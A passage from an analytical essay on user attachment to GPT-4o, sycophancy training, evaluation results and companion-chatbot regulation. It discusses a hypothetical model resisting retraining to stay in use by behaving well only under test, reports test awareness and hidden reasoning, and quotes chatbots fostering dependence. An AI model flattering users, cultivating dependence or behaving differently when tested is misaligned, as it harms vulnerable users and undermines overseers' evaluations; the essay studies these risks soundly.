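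After the release of GPT-5, Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and human evaluations to AI developers, ran a blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice, in which both models replied without being identified. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie. They marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. Surge AI concluded that people had a clear preference for GPT-4o, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight if there were no real difference between the models. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* describes a public site for voting on the same two models. Results were also divided among the people who chose to post theirs.

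A newcomer, then, would hardly have minded which model they got, while devoted users cried and signed petitions. What the devoted users valued must have been hard to notice in a single exchange, or mattered much more to them than to most people. Their attachment may have grown over months of use, as the training explanation suggests, or GPT-4o may have suited a few people unusually well from the start.

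To find out, researchers would have to test the attached users themselves. They could give each user either the old or the new model for several weeks, in the same interface, then ask which model it was and whether the user wanted to keep it. Users who couldn't tell the difference were probably missing a name, or a choice that OpenAI had taken away. Users who recognised GPT-4o and chose it again would be responding to the product. Their preference could still owe a great deal to the warmth the model was trained to show, because a blind comparison removes only the effect of the label. It is also a strange way to judge a relationship, since few dog owners would agree to choose between their own dog and a similar one without knowing which was which.

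### What a shaped preference is worth

On present evidence, the sceptic's claim about the model holds, because nobody has shown that GPT-4o carried a plan for its users from one conversation to another. Much of the claim about users holds too. GPT-4o had features that its successor lacked, and people could value those features without being deluded and resent losing the model without being attached to it. But the inference from "users love this product" to "this product is good for them" is weak. Users' love is weaker evidence of benefit when the company trained the product to be loved, and nobody has run any of the three tests on the people who loved it most.

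The product's role in forming these preferences is mainly a problem for the company. Galbraith criticized producers who justify what they make by pointing to wants they helped to create. Similarly, OpenAI could not cite people's devotion to GPT-4o as proof that its training had served them well. But that does not mean the company could disregard that devotion when it withdrew the model. A doctor who has prescribed a habit-forming drug has more reason than a stranger to help the patient stop safely, and could not justify stopping it overnight by saying that the prescription caused the craving.

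Hayek also had a deeper worry, that calling wants artificial would let other people justify overruling the consumer. OpenAI had its own commercial and legal interests when it decided what was good for GPT-4o's users. The critics who call those users deluded have tastes that were shaped by others too, and if we respected only preferences that nobody had shaped, we would respect hardly any.

How far to defer to users depends on what they are claiming. They are usually the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them, but they are much worse at judging whether the model was right about their illness or business plan, which is where training on approval misleads them most. Regulators also can't rely on users' preferences to decide how much harm to a vulnerable minority is acceptable for the sake of everyone else's comfort. The forum commenter who defended GPT-4o accepted that such a minority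 may exist, and regulators would face this choice even if training had never shaped anyone's tastes.

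## Does changing the training remove the effect?

If training on approval made GPT-4o warm and flattering, changing the approval signal should produce a chatbot that behaves differently and does nothing to restore the old behaviour. There is now some evidence on this, because OpenAI has changed its training several times since April 2025 and outside researchers have compared chatbots from different companies.

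### What a change in training can show

A habit comes from a model's weights and can't resist new training that changes them. A model with the lasting goal of being kept in use might resist, either by behaving as its trainers wanted during tests and flattering users afterwards, or by encouraging users to demand the old version.

If new training easily removes the warmth, that is only weak evidence against a goal, because the training could have removed the goal too. Suppose someone considers a habit and a goal equally likely, and expects new training to remove the behaviour 90% of the time if it is a habit and 70% of the time if it serves a goal. Success then raises the probability of a habit only from 50% to 56%, which is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7). Resistance would be far more informative. If a model with a goal would keep finding new ways to restore its warmth 20% of the time, and a model with a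 habit would seem to do so 1% of the time, seeing this happen would raise the probability of a goal from 50% to 95%. These percentages are invented, but other plausible ones would also make resistance much more informative than success.

If the chatbot stays warm after retraining, that alone does not mean it resisted the change. The new training may have missed some situations, or the warmth may have come from human writing or the developer's instructions.

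### What OpenAI changed and measured

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It then changed the training itself by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal, according to GPT-5's system card (the developer's report on the model's safety tests). This reward signal resembles the flattery penalty in the bicycle tyre example.

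Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page of collected test results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64%. The training explanation predicts this drop, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new training signal may not account for all of it.

OpenAI took longer to address attachment. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. The company also created an emotional reliance test, which checks whether a model breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In the current version, a simulated user pressures the model over a long conversation. The table shows the share of replies that broke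 the rules, calculated from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply, while Instant models answer more quickly.

| Generation | Reasoning model | Instant model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | – | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 3.7% |
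| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7% | – |

OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The rates fell quickly at first, but GPT-5.5 lost much of the improvement. The GPT-5.5 reasoning model also did worse than GPT-5.4 on similar tests of mental health and self-harm, so the cause was probably broader than extra warmth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra, the company's new leading model, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

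The Instant model's rate rose sevenfold between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, from 0.5% to 3.7%, but OpenAI found that the rise was not statistically significant. It also saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real users, so it released the model. That decision may have been reasonable, but a test that can't reliably distinguish between those two rates gives a company little basis for blocking a release, as OpenAI had promised to do. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to track progress.

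A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow this, has a new model write a different final reply, and classifies the result. It used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health than GPT-5.5, a fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Tests built from real conversations should be harder for a model to recognise, but replacing only the last reply cannot show how a relationship with the new model would have developed.

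Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to look for a hidden plan. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases. Neither finding concerns warmth, but both make a good test result weaker evidence that a model has no plan.

OpenAI's rules now say its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published statement of how the model should behave, also says Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that does not serve the person's real interests.

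### Eight models under pressure

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) measured how eight models responded to users who became steadily more attached. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, including Ray, a 58-year-old widower who opens with small talk. In each conversation, Claude treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it, relied on it in place of people, did all three, or did none of these. The researchers told Claude to keep pushing for up to 12 turns even if the chatbot objected.

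They ran 800 conversations and scored every reply on seven behaviours, such as returning affection or agreeing to replace human relationships. A score of 0 meant the chatbot kept a boundary, 1 meant it was neutral, and 3 meant it actively encouraged the user. The table gives the averages across all conversations.

| Model | Company | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.139 |
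| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.259 |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 0.393 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.403 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.801 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0.817 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 0.821 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | xAI | 0.987 |

When the user applied all three kinds of pressure, Gemini 3 Flash's score was 0.845 points higher than without pressure, and GPT-5's was 0.236 points higher. The two Claude models showed no significant rise and became slightly firmer about affection and dependence as these conversations went on, while the Gemini and Grok models gave way a little more with each turn. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first". In a separate 36-turn trial, the older Grok model called the user "my beloved".

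A Claude model produced these scores and might have favoured Anthropic, so Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the same conversations. It ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but its highest average score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the Claude judge. The judges also disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether one kind of pressure had the expected effect, and no human raters resolved the disagreements. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences between models.

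Singh and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to companies' choices after the initial training on text, because models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size. That is plausible, but the companies also differ in their training text, and nobody varied the approval signal while holding everything else fixed. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots can avoid encouraging attachment than that training on user approval caused them to encourage it.

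The benchmark also does not measure warmth itself. The Claude models scored highest for repeatedly reassuring users, so they apparently kept comforting users while declining to become their closest companion. If so, a developer may be able to reduce dependence without making a chatbot cold.

### Corrections that stay local

A model can do well on one of these tests and still flatter people elsewhere. Willison quotes a 2026 study by Anthropic, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these subjects as exceptions. Preference training should produce the most flattery on subjects like these, where answers are hard to check and people often hope for agreement.

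Developers can penalise a failure they know how to measure, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. Attachment that grows over months is harder to penalise because it is harder to measure.

New training may also fail to change a chatbot's behavior in situations it didn't cover. A chatbot might learn to refuse romantic roleplay but still praise every poem a lonely user sends it. We would expect this if warmth is a collection of habits that training changes one at a time.

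If developers keep the approval signal and add safeguards, the model can still learn whatever the safeguards miss, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

All these tests score the chatbot's replies, and none measures whether people become less attached. Colder replies could fail to reduce attachment, since participants in the British trial came to like the colder models more over the month. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents and simulated conversations to learn how unhealthy attachments develop (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Developers could eventually use such simulations before releasing a model, but a simulated user can only imitate becoming attached.

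Some causes of attachment may also lie outside the training. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers. The posters described memory, roleplay and constant availability as part of the bond, and knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. The posts cannot show what would have happened without these features, and memory made little difference in the British trial of adults. Still, the posts are a reason to consider the researchers' other proposals, such as letting users control what the chatbot remembers and helping them leave.

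### Slower ratings and adjustable warmth

Developers could also keep using users' approval as a signal but collect it later. A chatbot might ask after a week whether its advice had helped, once the user had acted on it. This would catch advice that people came to regret, but not false beliefs they still held. Fewer people would also answer, especially if they had stopped using the chatbot.

Ratings collected after several weeks of use would probably favour warmth less. In the British trial, the warm models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4 in a month. If the gap between the two replies' scores in the tyre example shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.405 to about 0.147. With β at 0.1, training would then raise the warm reply's share from 50% to 81%, instead of 98%. Collecting ratings later would therefore reduce the effect, but training would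 still greatly amplify a small preference.

The result depends largely on what users are asked. Participants in the British trial did not find the warm models significantly more helpful, so asking users about helpfulness after a month might give warmth almost no advantage. Asking whether they would miss the chatbot would reward attachment directly, turning a by-product effect into a selected effect.

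Late ratings are also hard to learn from. Suppose one rating covers a month of 100 replies that contribute to it equally. Each reply then has a hundredth of the effect it would have if it were rated separately. Detecting that smaller effect takes about 10,000 times as many ratings, because the number needed grows with the square of the reduction.

A company could avoid this problem by comparing whole models instead of replies, giving each to a random group of users for several weeks. The main drawback would be the delay. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. If engineers had tested each one for twelve weeks before building the next, the tests alone would have taken 60 weeks. Some users would also spend those weeks with a model that turned out to be bad for them.

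Another option is to let people choose the tone. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said that one default could not suit everyone when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT now has settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Such settings respect users' right to choose, and they let people get plain replies even if most users prefer warmer ones. But the people most likely to become attached may well choose the warmest setting. The developer would need to check each setting for sycophancy, so that someone who asks for a friendlier voice doesn't also get worse advice. It would also have to avoid treating the most popular setting as evidence that everyone should have it.

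### The pull back towards warmth

GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and many users complained that it was cold. On 15 August 2025, eight days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because people found it too formal. The change added small touches such as "Good question", and OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

In this episode users asked for the warmth and the company supplied it. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 itself worked to bring it back.

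OpenAI's claim that it added warmth without flattery is credible, because a developer can penalise flattery without penalising warmth. Commercial pressure makes it harder to keep the two separate. In October 2025, the same month OpenAI published its work on emotional reliance, the head of ChatGPT was pointing staff to a target of 5% more daily users. Managers can see a rise in daily users within days, whereas harm to a few attached users may take months to appear and is hard to trace to any one update. The rise in relationship-seeking across 100 models released up to 2025 suggests that OpenAI was not the only company moving towards warmth.

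If only one company makes its chatbot less warm, it may also lose users to a warmer competitor, and those users would be no less attached than before. This is the strongest reason for rules that apply to every company.

### Rules that apply whatever the model intends

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. These duties apply whether or not the model or its developer meant to make anyone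 attached.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft went further than California's law. It prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact or encourage dependence. It also required them to watch for signs of dependence and step in when users showed them, to remind users after two hours of continuous use, and to provide an easy way to leave.

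The ban on design goals would apply to a company that trained a chatbot to make leaving painful. But a company that trained only on thumbs-up ratings could say that dependence was never its goal, so the duty to watch for dependence matters more when attachment is a by-product. The EU AI Act addresses the same problem by covering a system's effect as well as its objective, though only where the system uses a prohibited technique and there is a risk of significant harm.

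Inspectors can easily check reminders and disclosure, but these measures don't change the training signal, and many attached users already know that they are talking to a program. A rule that addressed the cause more directly would require companies to disclose which approval signals they use in training and release decisions, and to measure users' dependence before and after a major update. Companies would object to revealing commercial methods, and regulators would first need a better test of dependence than those available now.
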